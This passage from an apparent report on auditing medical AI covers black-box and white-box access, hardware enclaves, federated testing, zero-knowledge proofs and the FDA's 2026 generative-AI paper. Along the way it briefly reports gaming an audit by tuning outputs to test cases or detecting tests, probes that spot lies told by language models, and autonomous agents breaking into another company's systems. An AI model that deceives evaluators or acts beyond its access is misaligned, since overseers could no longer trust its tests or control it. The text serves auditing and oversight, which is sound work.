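Casper and colleagues reviewed the methods available to auditors and concluded that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter. They can't study a product's components separately, so they may not know whether a missed pneumonia comes from the part that outlines the lungs or the part that scores them. A developer that knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for them without fixing the underlying flaw.

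White-box access gives the auditor better tools for finding failures. A program can use the model's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, and then alter the pixels that matter most. A black-box auditor has to estimate these effects from many queries. The model's internal values may also show what it can distinguish. If no classifier could tell from the pneumonia model's internal values whether a film came from a portable scanner, that would be good evidence that the model does not rely on the scanner. If a classifier could tell, the auditor would still need to test whether this information affects the score.

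Cen and Alur take a more favourable view of black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. They argue that it works for any type of model, reflects how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more access, and Cen later worked with Goyal and Ho to measure this.

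Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Across three tasks, they varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was.

On the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone, given enough of them.

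On the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. With only yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, however much data the probe had. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

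The third task was to recognise lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With access to one internal layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

These results support Casper and colleagues where a developer may cheat or a model may be deceptive, and Cen and Alur where the auditor only wants to compare outputs between groups. The results are indirect evidence about medical products. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and artificial data, and the team did not test whether access to weights, training data or logs helps auditors. The fairness task also required no diagnoses, whereas an auditor comparing missed pneumonias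 between groups needs a reliable diagnosis for every chest X-ray.

An auditor of the pneumonia software who has to choose between the model's internals and several thousand more labelled films should usually choose the films. A simpler defence against a company that swaps its answers is to run an installed copy on a computer the company does not control. The copy could still behave differently if it detected a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did during emissions checks, so the auditor should use ordinary-looking films and check that the copy's hash matches that of the version in hospitals. The auditor still needs the patient lists and run logs to judge the company's own figures.

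### Inspecting the material where it is

The simplest way to protect confidential files is to keep them at the company and have the auditor review them there. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, works on a company computer and lets the company check any notes before leaving. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts.

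An auditor could compare the pneumonia company's patient lists in an hour and read the main parts of the run log in a day or two. If the data agreements allow it, independent radiologists could reread 400 films on the company's screens, which would take about 13 hours at two minutes a film. The cost is mostly wages and travel, and it hardly depends on the size of the model.

The terms of an auditor's visit matter as much as the access granted. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the removed passages contained trade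 secrets or unwelcome findings.

In a medical audit, the auditor should therefore choose the samples and write the conclusions. The company could ask to have a trade secret removed, and a neutral person could rule on disputed passages. Even then, an auditor on a visit sees only the files the company produced. If the company deleted 19 failed runs beforehand, the auditor must find traces of them elsewhere, for instance in the computing bills.

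An auditor can also work remotely in a secure research environment like the one that kept patients' images from the companies in the London study. An audit of training data could use the same arrangement to protect a company's films from the auditor's competitors and clients. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors write their tests using mock data and a mock model, then submit them to run on the real ones. They also describe interfaces that let auditors run calculations on a model's internals without copying its weights. Such interfaces need careful design because some intermediate results would let a user reconstruct the weights.

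The operator of the environment checks results before releasing them, and many operators withhold very small counts to protect patients' identities. This can hide important findings. If the software missed four pneumonias among women over 80, the auditor might see only "fewer than ten". The auditor also can examine only the files that someone has put in the environment. A hospital or university that received the files directly from their source should therefore run it, not the company under audit.

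### Hardware enclaves

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory. The owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using enclaves when the model's owner and the auditor do not trust each other, and tested a prototype on Meta's Llama-3.1 language model. A test of the pneumonia software could work like this:

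1. The company and the auditor agree on a test program and read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash. Both sides check that it matches the code they read.
3. The company sends its model and the auditor sends labelled films, each encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results, along with hashes of the model and films.

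The test keeps the films hidden from the company and the model's weights hidden from the auditor. The signed result shows which program, model and films produced the figures. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the results in a public registry, so that users can later check whether the model they are using is the one that passed.

Enclaves are fast enough for large models, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that both sides have to trust the chip's maker and design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. Some of these require physical access to the machine, so it is safer for a neutral host to keep it than for either party to do so. The program can also leak information if it releases too much, such as a separate score for every film.

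A company could train its next model in an enclave and obtain a signed record linking the data, the code and the final weights. This would cost far less than the cryptographic proofs described below. But the company would have to arrange it before training starts, and it could still train several models this way and show the auditor only one record.

### Testing at several hospitals without pooling records

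In federated testing, the software goes to the data. Each hospital runs the same version on its own patients, compares the output with its own labels and sends back only totals. Suppose three hospitals report these results for patients with pneumonia:

| Hospital | Pneumonias | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| B | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| C | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 172 | 86% |

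The auditor learns that the software has a problem at hospital C without seeing any films. The overall figure of 86% would not have shown this. Hospitals that do not want to reveal their own figures can disguise them. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel when the auditor adds up the totals, but the auditor can no longer see that hospital C is different.

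Sensitivity is easy to combine across hospitals because it needs only counts. An exact overall AUROC requires comparing the scores of patients from different hospitals, so the hospitals would have to share at least the distribution of their scores. The computing is cheap, and most of the cost is in labelling the cases and installing the software at every site. The auditor has to trust that each hospital defines pneumonia in the same way, and the company has to trust the hospitals with a copy of its product. Hospital C's result could reflect its old scanners or its unusual labels, so someone there still has to look at the 15 missed films. The auditor also can't learn from federated testing how the company trained the model.

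### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and it doesn't rely on a special chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights or data, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the company from changing them later. It then rewrites the calculation being proved as a large set of equations and uses a proving program to show that it knows secret values that satisfy the equations and match the commitment.

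The auditor does not have to check every equation, because the method turns the company's claims into polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the company's polynomial is wrong and the auditor picks one of *p* possible points at random, the chance of missing the error is therefore at most:

d / p

With a degree of one million and about 2⁶¹ possible points, this is less than one in two trillion. In the systems that Xia and colleagues describe, checking a proof typically takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. Most of the computation goes into making the proof.

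A company can prove how its model scored on a test without showing the auditor the model's weights. The company commits to its model before the auditor reveals the test cases, so it cannot adjust the model to the test. It then proves what the committed model scored on those cases. Liang and colleagues designed such a procedure for large language models, covering measures such as the difference in performance between two groups. They timed their prototype's main calculations separately. Because the company sees the test cases, the auditor of the pneumonia software would need permission to give it patients' films, and new films for the next test. An enclave can keep both the weights and the test cases secret.

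Proving a small image model's output already takes a reasonable amount of time. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) did this for one image in just under eight seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, 1,000 images would take a little over two hours, although larger images and models would take longer.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) deals with a company that might choose or change the cases before an audit. Each client gives the auditor a commitment to its query, so the company can't alter the recorded queries later. A hospital could do the same for every film it sends to the pneumonia software. The company could then prove how often the software had flagged films from men and women in real use. But equal flag rates are the wrong goal if pneumonia is more common in one group. To compare missed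 cases, the hospital would also have to commit to each patient's diagnosis.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a system for proving how a model was trained. The company commits to every training example, uses a public source of random numbers to set their order, and proves that it carried out each update of the weights correctly. It then commits to the final weights. Afterwards, it can answer questions about the hidden data with further proofs. The pneumonia company could prove, for instance, that no patient code appears in both the training and test sets, without revealing any of the codes.

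One of the team's experiments used 15,557 images of 23 skin diseases. The proofs require simplified arithmetic, which had little effect on accuracy. The model was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% after ordinary training. Neither version was accurate enough for a clinic. In general, proving a training run could cost as little as $282 if the company accepted a loss of about 1% in accuracy. Checking the demographics of a separate set of 1,020 images cost $108 and involved the same calculations as a copyright check.

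The current costs vary widely with the task:

| What the company proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The output for one image (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters | About 7.8 seconds |
| One training update on one image (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | MobileNet v2, a small image model | 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision |
| One fine-tuning step (Xia and colleagues) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
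| The main calculations for a test text of 512 word pieces (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

These times come from different machines and methods, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Another system, *zkDL* (2023), proved an update on 64 examples in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that *zkDL* left out softmax, the step that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities.

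If 150,000 of the pneumonia company's films are for training, proving one pass through them at the ZkAudit speeds would take a single machine between 82 days and 19 months. Training usually requires many passes. The company could spread the work over many machines but would still pay for the same amount of computing. For the larger models, each fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long to prove as to perform, so proving 10,000 steps would take one graphics processor two to four weeks. The proof would cover only the training of a small set of added weights, not the original training of the large model.

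The computation needed for proofs is falling quickly for some tasks. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's system that proves the outputs of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 word pieces a second. For training, having an auditor re-run the work still takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but unlike the proof, it requires the company to trust the auditor with the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to make the second run match the first exactly. The company calculates with extra precision and records how it rounded the results, and the auditor rounds the same way. The paper estimates that this is about 220 times as efficient per step as an early zero-knowledge proof for an image model.

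A valid proof of training covers only the run the company chose to prove, and the company might have trained 20 models and picked the one that did best on the test set. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some companies consider a secret. A proof about a committed model does not show that hospitals are using that model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with other methods, such as an enclave at the site where the software runs. A hospital with its own installed copy could also compare the hashes, if the audit linked the commitment to the files the company ships.

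### Whether the records were true

Suppose an employee of the pneumonia company changed 5,000 labels before the company committed to its data. The proof of training would still be valid, because the company did train the model on those labels. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. Enclaves have the same weakness, as does a secure research environment if the company supplies the data.

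Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between showing where data came from and showing that the data are correct. For example, when a program fetches a weather report, the technology can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

Hospitals could provide the first kind of guarantee by digitally signing every film and diagnosis when they export them. The company would then have to prove that it trained only on signed records, and it could not invent patients or alter labels without being caught. The hospitals should also sign the complete list of exported films. Otherwise the company could drop inconvenient films and still have a valid signature for every film it kept. If the original files have not changed, the hospitals could check the 200,000 films already at the company by repeating the export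 and comparing hashes.

If a radiologist at one of the hospitals overlooked a pneumonia, the hospital would unknowingly sign the wrong diagnosis. To estimate how often this happened, the auditor still needs independent readers to relabel a sample, which would take far less time than proving a single pass of training.

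## Medical products built on another company's general-purpose model

The pneumonia company can show an auditor its training records because it trained the model itself. Suppose it now wants to sell a second product, which drafts the radiologist's report from the chest X-ray and the patient's record. Training a model from scratch to write good medical prose would cost more than a small company can afford, so it builds the product on a foundation model from a large AI company. If an auditor asks for the foundation model's training data or run logs, the pneumonia company can't provide them, because it has never seen them.

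Companies are already developing such products. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to two tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, one from Aidoc and the other from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. The designation gives a maker closer contact with reviewers and priority review. The FDA's parent department told the outlet that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites UpDoc's software as an example of a large language model cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation but follows a fixed medical protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

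### What the device maker can see

In the simplest arrangement, the product sends the film and the record to the supplier's computers and receives a draft. The pneumonia company writes the prompt, the standing instruction sent with every film. It may also add a retrieval step that looks up the patient's earlier reports, and guardrails that block certain outputs. Some suppliers offer fine-tuning, or further training on the customer's examples.

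Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that products built on other companies' models often come with little information about the model's architecture, training methods and data. In a paper for its November 2024 advisory meeting, the FDA pointed out that the datasets can be too large for even the developers to know all their contents.

An auditor can therefore check the films and reports that the pneumonia company used for fine-tuning, but not the much larger collection used to train the original model. Nobody outside the supplier can compare the test patients with the people in that collection, count how many versions the supplier tried, or repeat the training. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the auditor can't calculate a hash of its weights to confirm that hospitals get the version that passed the test.

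The auditor can still measure errors on new films, compare groups of patients and test for shortcuts, because these checks need only black-box access. With a generative model, the auditor should also run each film through the product several times, since the same input can produce different drafts. If a film shows a collapsed lung and the product mentions it in nine drafts out of ten, a single run will usually miss the omission.

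### Contaminated test questions

Many tests of medical language models use published questions, such as those from licensing exams. A model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar case. This form of data leakage is called benchmark contamination, and the device maker can't rule it out.

Suppose a public test has 1,000 questions, of which 300 were in the model's training data. If the model answers 98% of those correctly and 80% of the others, its overall score is 85.4%. On 1,000 new questions of the same difficulty, it would score about 80%. With access to the training data, an auditor could search for the 300 questions and leave them out. Without it, the auditor has to write new questions, or reword the old ones and change their details, and see whether the score drops. If the new questions might be harder, a drop only suggests that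 the training data inflated the original score.

According to Innolitics, the FDA recognises three weaknesses of public tests: contamination, saturation (so many models score near the maximum that the test no longer separates them) and lack of representativeness. The best protection against contamination is to keep the test secret, but this is difficult when the supplier runs the model, because it receives a copy of every question the auditor submits. The contract should therefore forbid the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them, and the auditor should replace some of them regularly.

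### When the supplier changes the model

After the device is on the market, a supplier may release a new version of its model, adjust a safety filter or change its server settings, and any of these can change the drafts. The pneumonia company may not hear about it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises device makers to review their contract terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights and incident response.

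One safeguard is to pin the version, so that the product keeps calling one dated release instead of the newest. But suppliers eventually withdraw old releases. Suppose the supplier gives six months' notice, the pneumonia company needs two months to test the replacement, and the FDA takes five months to review it. Hospitals would have no working product for a month.

Innolitics suggested in 2024 that a maker could also rerun a fixed performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Suppose the pneumonia company tests on 500 films with urgent findings, and the drafts normally mention the finding for about 480 of them. A count of 475 on one night would mean little because the drafts vary from run to run, but 440 would be strong evidence that something had changed. The test won't detect a change that affects only patients unlike those in the 500 films.

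A predetermined change control plan lets a maker carry out changes that the FDA has authorised in advance. It is poorly suited to a supplier's model updates because the maker doesn't know what the supplier will change. The plan could specify the tests that any new version must pass, but then the FDA would be approving the tests rather than the change itself. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering requirements for such updates that range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the update takes effect.

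### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that many companies had expected draft guidance. It adds that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later, so formal rules for generative AI could also be years away.

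The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
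3. It takes an action under a health professional's supervision.
4. It takes an action fully on its own.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on this axis, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, although both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

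The FDA would judge an output by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The agency would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chatbot can start with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. A function for patients may count as riskier than the same function for doctors, since patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

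The report drafter is hard to place on the grid. A draft that describes a shadow on the lung gives the radiologist information, but one that recommends an urgent CT scan directs an action. A draft that misses a collapsed lung could lead to severe harm, although a radiologist should read the film before signing. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. The agency also does not settle which generative software counts as a device.

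### Testing a device like a doctor

Open-ended software can receive far more kinds of input than anyone could test. The FDA compares such software to a medical student, who passes exams and works under supervision without having seen every possible case. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" assessment with two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

Benchmarking means running the device through a large set of prepared cases outside patient care. The FDA proposes ten elements, from which a maker would choose according to the device's use and risk. Innolitics gives the details:

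| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether the device sends urgent cases for help in time, without falsely reassuring people or sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Whether hostile prompts or long conversations lead it astray; refusing proper requests also counts as a failure |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it avoids false confidence and refers doubtful cases to a clinician |
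| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks follow-up questions and avoids settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether people understand it, and whether it pressures them or encourages blind trust |
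| Generalisability | Robustness | Whether answers hold when the tester repeats, rewords or reorders the input |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Carrying out tasks in several steps | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool fails and asks a person before doing anything irreversible |

The last element applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The maker would set the methods and pass marks before testing. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not discuss where the pass marks should come from. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or methods.

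The FDA wants makers to test the finished device, "not the foundation model standing alone". The law firm WSGR explains that the prompt, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and user interface can all affect performance. A high exam score for the foundation model is therefore weak evidence that the report drafter performs well. This part of the proposal helps auditors because they can test the whole product without access to the supplier's confidential information.

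Clinical confirmation then checks the device on real or realistic cases. The FDA lists five approaches, from the least to the most demanding:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- shadow deployment, in which it runs in a hospital but staff don't see its output;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

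Not every device would need a prospective study. A shadow deployment would be a sensible minimum for the report drafter, because the prepared cases may not include the incomplete records and poor-quality films seen on a busy night.

Whether the product passes also depends on what it is compared with. The FDA suggests that where no single answer is right, a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice could set the standard. If the drafts omit 3% of urgent findings, while a panel omits 1% and a typical radiologist 4%, the product fails against the panel but passes against the radiologist. WSGR adds that the FDA might compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which in some places is a long wait for a specialist. Testing the radiologist and the product together may also make more sense, since hospitals will use them that way.

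### Who marks the answers

The FDA's principle is that the adjudicators who decide whether each free-text answer is acceptable should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. Independence from the developer matters because the developer would also gain from a good result, which it could use to attract other medical customers.

Expert time is expensive, so makers want another language model to do some of the marking. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scalability. The FDA is open to language models as adjudicators but would apply the same independence requirement. A version of the supplier's own model would probably not qualify, and it might also miss mistakes it tends to make.

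Innolitics proposes having people mark 1,000 reports, using those to prepare a model that marks the rest, and having engineers and radiologists check that they accept more than 95% of the model's verdicts. That figure can mislead when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 draft reports contain a serious error, a model that passes every draft is right 98% of the time but finds none of the errors. An auditor should instead measure the share of known serious errors that the model catches, though 20 errors are too few to measure this precisely.

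The FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could take on some of this work. WSGR lists possible tasks, including keeping secret test sets, carrying out or assessing parts of the testing, providing expert adjudicators and developing standards. The FDA points to two existing programmes as possible templates. In one, accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards, and in the other, the agency qualifies tools that many makers can then use. A secret test set shared by several makers would make their scores comparable and reduce contamination, provided its keeper limits how often each maker can test against it.

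### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The most disputed idea is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale, which the FDA is considering, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The article describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after changes, independent clinicians could review samples of real outputs, and statistical checks could test for drift. Other software might do some of the monitoring, but someone would have to test that software too.

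Innolitics strongly supports accepting a smaller study before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the model and the patients change, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring, but Innolitics' clients would also benefit from a smaller study, and patients would bear the risk of failures until monitoring caught them.

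If the pneumonia company tests its drafter on 300 films with urgent findings and no draft omits the finding, it can claim with 95% confidence that the true omission rate is below about 1%. With only 60 such films and no omissions, the limit is about 5%. If hospitals draft 50,000 reports a month and 2% of the films show an urgent finding, a 1% rate means 10 omissions a month and a 5% rate means 50.

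Monitoring may be slow to reveal the difference. If the drafts omit 5% of urgent findings and independent clinicians review 200 random reports a month, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing an omission that month. They would do much better to pick 200 films for which the radiologist's final report mentions an urgent finding and compare the drafts with those reports, where they could expect to find about 10 omissions. As with the pneumonia flags, they should also reread some films blind, because some radiologists will have relied on the draft.

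The trade therefore makes sense only if the maker commits to a specific monitoring method and to a result that would trigger withdrawal. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance allowed companies to settle some remaining questions with data collected after sale, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The FDA is trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

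### The Foundation Model Device Master File

The FDA already lets suppliers of parts and materials submit confidential information in a device master file. With the supplier's permission, a device maker can refer to the file, which FDA reviewers can read but the device maker can't. In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests a voluntary version for foundation models.

The model's developer, or a company that offers the model through its platform, would send the file directly to the FDA. Hall Render and Innolitics list what it could contain:

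- the architecture and the origin of the training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and typical failures in healthcare;
- results on medical tests, including results for subgroups;
- guardrails;
- commitments to give notice of updates;
- whether logs of the model's activity are available for audit.

The file would save work because 50 device makers could refer to the same one. But it would not clear the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes.

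In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared the idea to the way a maker of gel capsules can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsules. The comparison explains the confidentiality well. But a capsule maker can specify its ingredients and test each batch against the recipe, whereas a reviewer cannot predict from a description of a foundation model's training data how well the model will describe a collapsed lung.

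As with an ordinary submission, the reviewer would also be relying on the developer's own account. If the developer states in the file that it removed published medical questions from the training data, the FDA could confirm this only by searching the data or relying on someone who had. The pneumonia company, its hospitals and any auditor they hire would see nothing unless the developer chose to show them.

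A developer has few reasons to volunteer information about its model, and according to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges this "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers may account for a tiny share of a large AI company's sales. A detailed account of the training data could also cause trouble if the developer had used some of them without permission, and a commitment to announce updates would limit its freedom to change the model. Innolitics thinks a developer could use disclosure to attract device makers, who would find it easier to get their products cleared. That could work if the FDA asked for noticeably more testing from makers whose supplier had not filed, but the supplier would gain little by filing if the FDA accepted a similar submission either way.

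### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) mentions patients, healthcare providers and device firms among the commenters.

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also asked for manufacturer accountability. It wants change control plans and joint federal and state sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The AMA,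 the largest association of American doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

Providers are right that a hospital can't inspect a foundation model. The product has two makers, the model's supplier and the pneumonia company, and the pneumonia company answers to the FDA. It can't inspect the model either, but it can test its product and refuse to release a bad version. If the supplier changes the model, holding the pneumonia company responsible will prevent harm only if that company can detect the change or has a contract requiring the supplier to announce it. Hospitals also keep some responsibility, since the pneumonia company can't see how their staff use the drafts.

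The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has members on both sides of this relationship, and its letter drew on feedback from device makers, foundation-model companies and health systems. The Chamber supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to create a new classification system. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design their products around the categories instead of the risks.

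The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that software has a doctor's general ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, with a clear account of where the device is unreliable. This would help an auditor, who could check whether a report drafter mentions at least 97% of collapsed lungs on emergency films much more easily than whether it is competent in radiology. The two approaches may differ less than the Chamber implies in its letter, since the FDA would also choose its elements according to the intended use.

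Device makers had mixed reactions to the paper. Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership companies could face a patchwork of rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, and the American College of Radiology replied that the agency needed to update its procedures. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. American states license doctors, so a device that the FDA examines like a doctor might not fit clearly under either state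 licensing or federal device regulation.

### Auditing the supplier or opening the model

A master file would give the FDA the supplier's account, which an outside auditor could check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine leading AI companies' claims about safety and security, with secure access to confidential information. With this access, auditors, unlike a device maker, could search the training data for the questions in a medical test, compare the description of the data with the supplier's records, and check whether past updates came with the promised notice.

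One audit of a supplier could serve every device built on its model, which would be far cheaper than having each device maker negotiate its own access. However, an audit of general safety and security, such as whether criminals could steal or misuse the model, may not include any medical questions unless device makers or the FDA ask for them. It also can't replace tests of the finished product, because the auditors would not see the pneumonia company's prompt or the hospital's films. The supplier also has to agree to the audit, and a supplier with little reason to file a voluntary document has even less reason to let auditors into its offices for a few medical customers.

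The other option is to avoid depending on a closed supplier. Many developers publish their models' weights. A device maker that downloads such a model can keep the same version indefinitely, and an auditor can compare hashes to check that it is the version that was tested. This prevents unannounced updates, but the training data usually remain secret, so auditors still can't check where the data came from or whether they include test questions. *Fully Open Meditron* (May 2026) takes the more demanding approach of making a medical model fully open. When the data and training code are public along with the weights, anyone can search the data for test questions, look for missing groups of patients, or repeat part of the training.

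Developers of a fully open medical model have to publish its training data, so they usually can't use hospital records. They have to rely on material such as research papers, guidelines and invented cases, which may not prepare a model for the abbreviations and gaps in real notes. The pneumonia company could fine-tune an open model on its hospitals' private reports. The public couldn't see those reports, but the company would hold them and could show them to an auditor.

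A device maker that compares open and closed models by their published scores could easily choose the wrong one. The closed model in the earlier example scored 85.4% on a public test but would score about 80% on new questions. If an open model scored 82% on the same test, and a search showed that none of the questions were in its training data, it would probably be the better model.

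## Proposals for independent assessment bodies

Few hospitals could search a foundation model's training data, compare the pneumonia company's patient lists or have thousands of films relabelled, even if the companies allowed it. An outside body could do the work once and share the result with every customer. Notified bodies and the FDA's accredited reviewers already do some of this, but mainly from what the maker submits. Since 2018, international agencies, American hospitals, accreditors and a commercial testing firm have proposed or set up other arrangements. How much hospitals can learn from each depends on what the assessor gets to see, while the consequences of failing determine how it affects companies.

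### The ITU and WHO framework

In 2018, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the World Health Organization set up a focus group on AI for health, whose work included developing a procedure for auditing medical AI. Oala and colleagues, who helped develop the procedure, envisage an independent body, perhaps appointed by a government, that would examine a tool and write a standard report on its strengths and limitations. Manufacturers and researchers could use the same methods to check their own work.

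An audit team would need three kinds of expertise. Technical experts would test the model's accuracy, its results for different groups and its response to altered inputs, and would check the sample size and label quality. Clinical experts would judge whether the tool helps patients and staff in its intended setting. Regulatory experts would compare the tool with the applicable laws and standards, using a checklist that covers its whole life cycle and marks the items to check first when time is short. For the pneumonia software, the technical experts would count missed pneumonias, the clinical experts would find out whether radiologists read the flagged films sooner, and the regulatory experts would look for a written labelling rule.

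The group also built a demonstration platform to speed up the work. It calculates performance measures, collects the user's answers to a questionnaire and combines the two in a report card. The answers are self-reported, so an auditor would have to confirm them.

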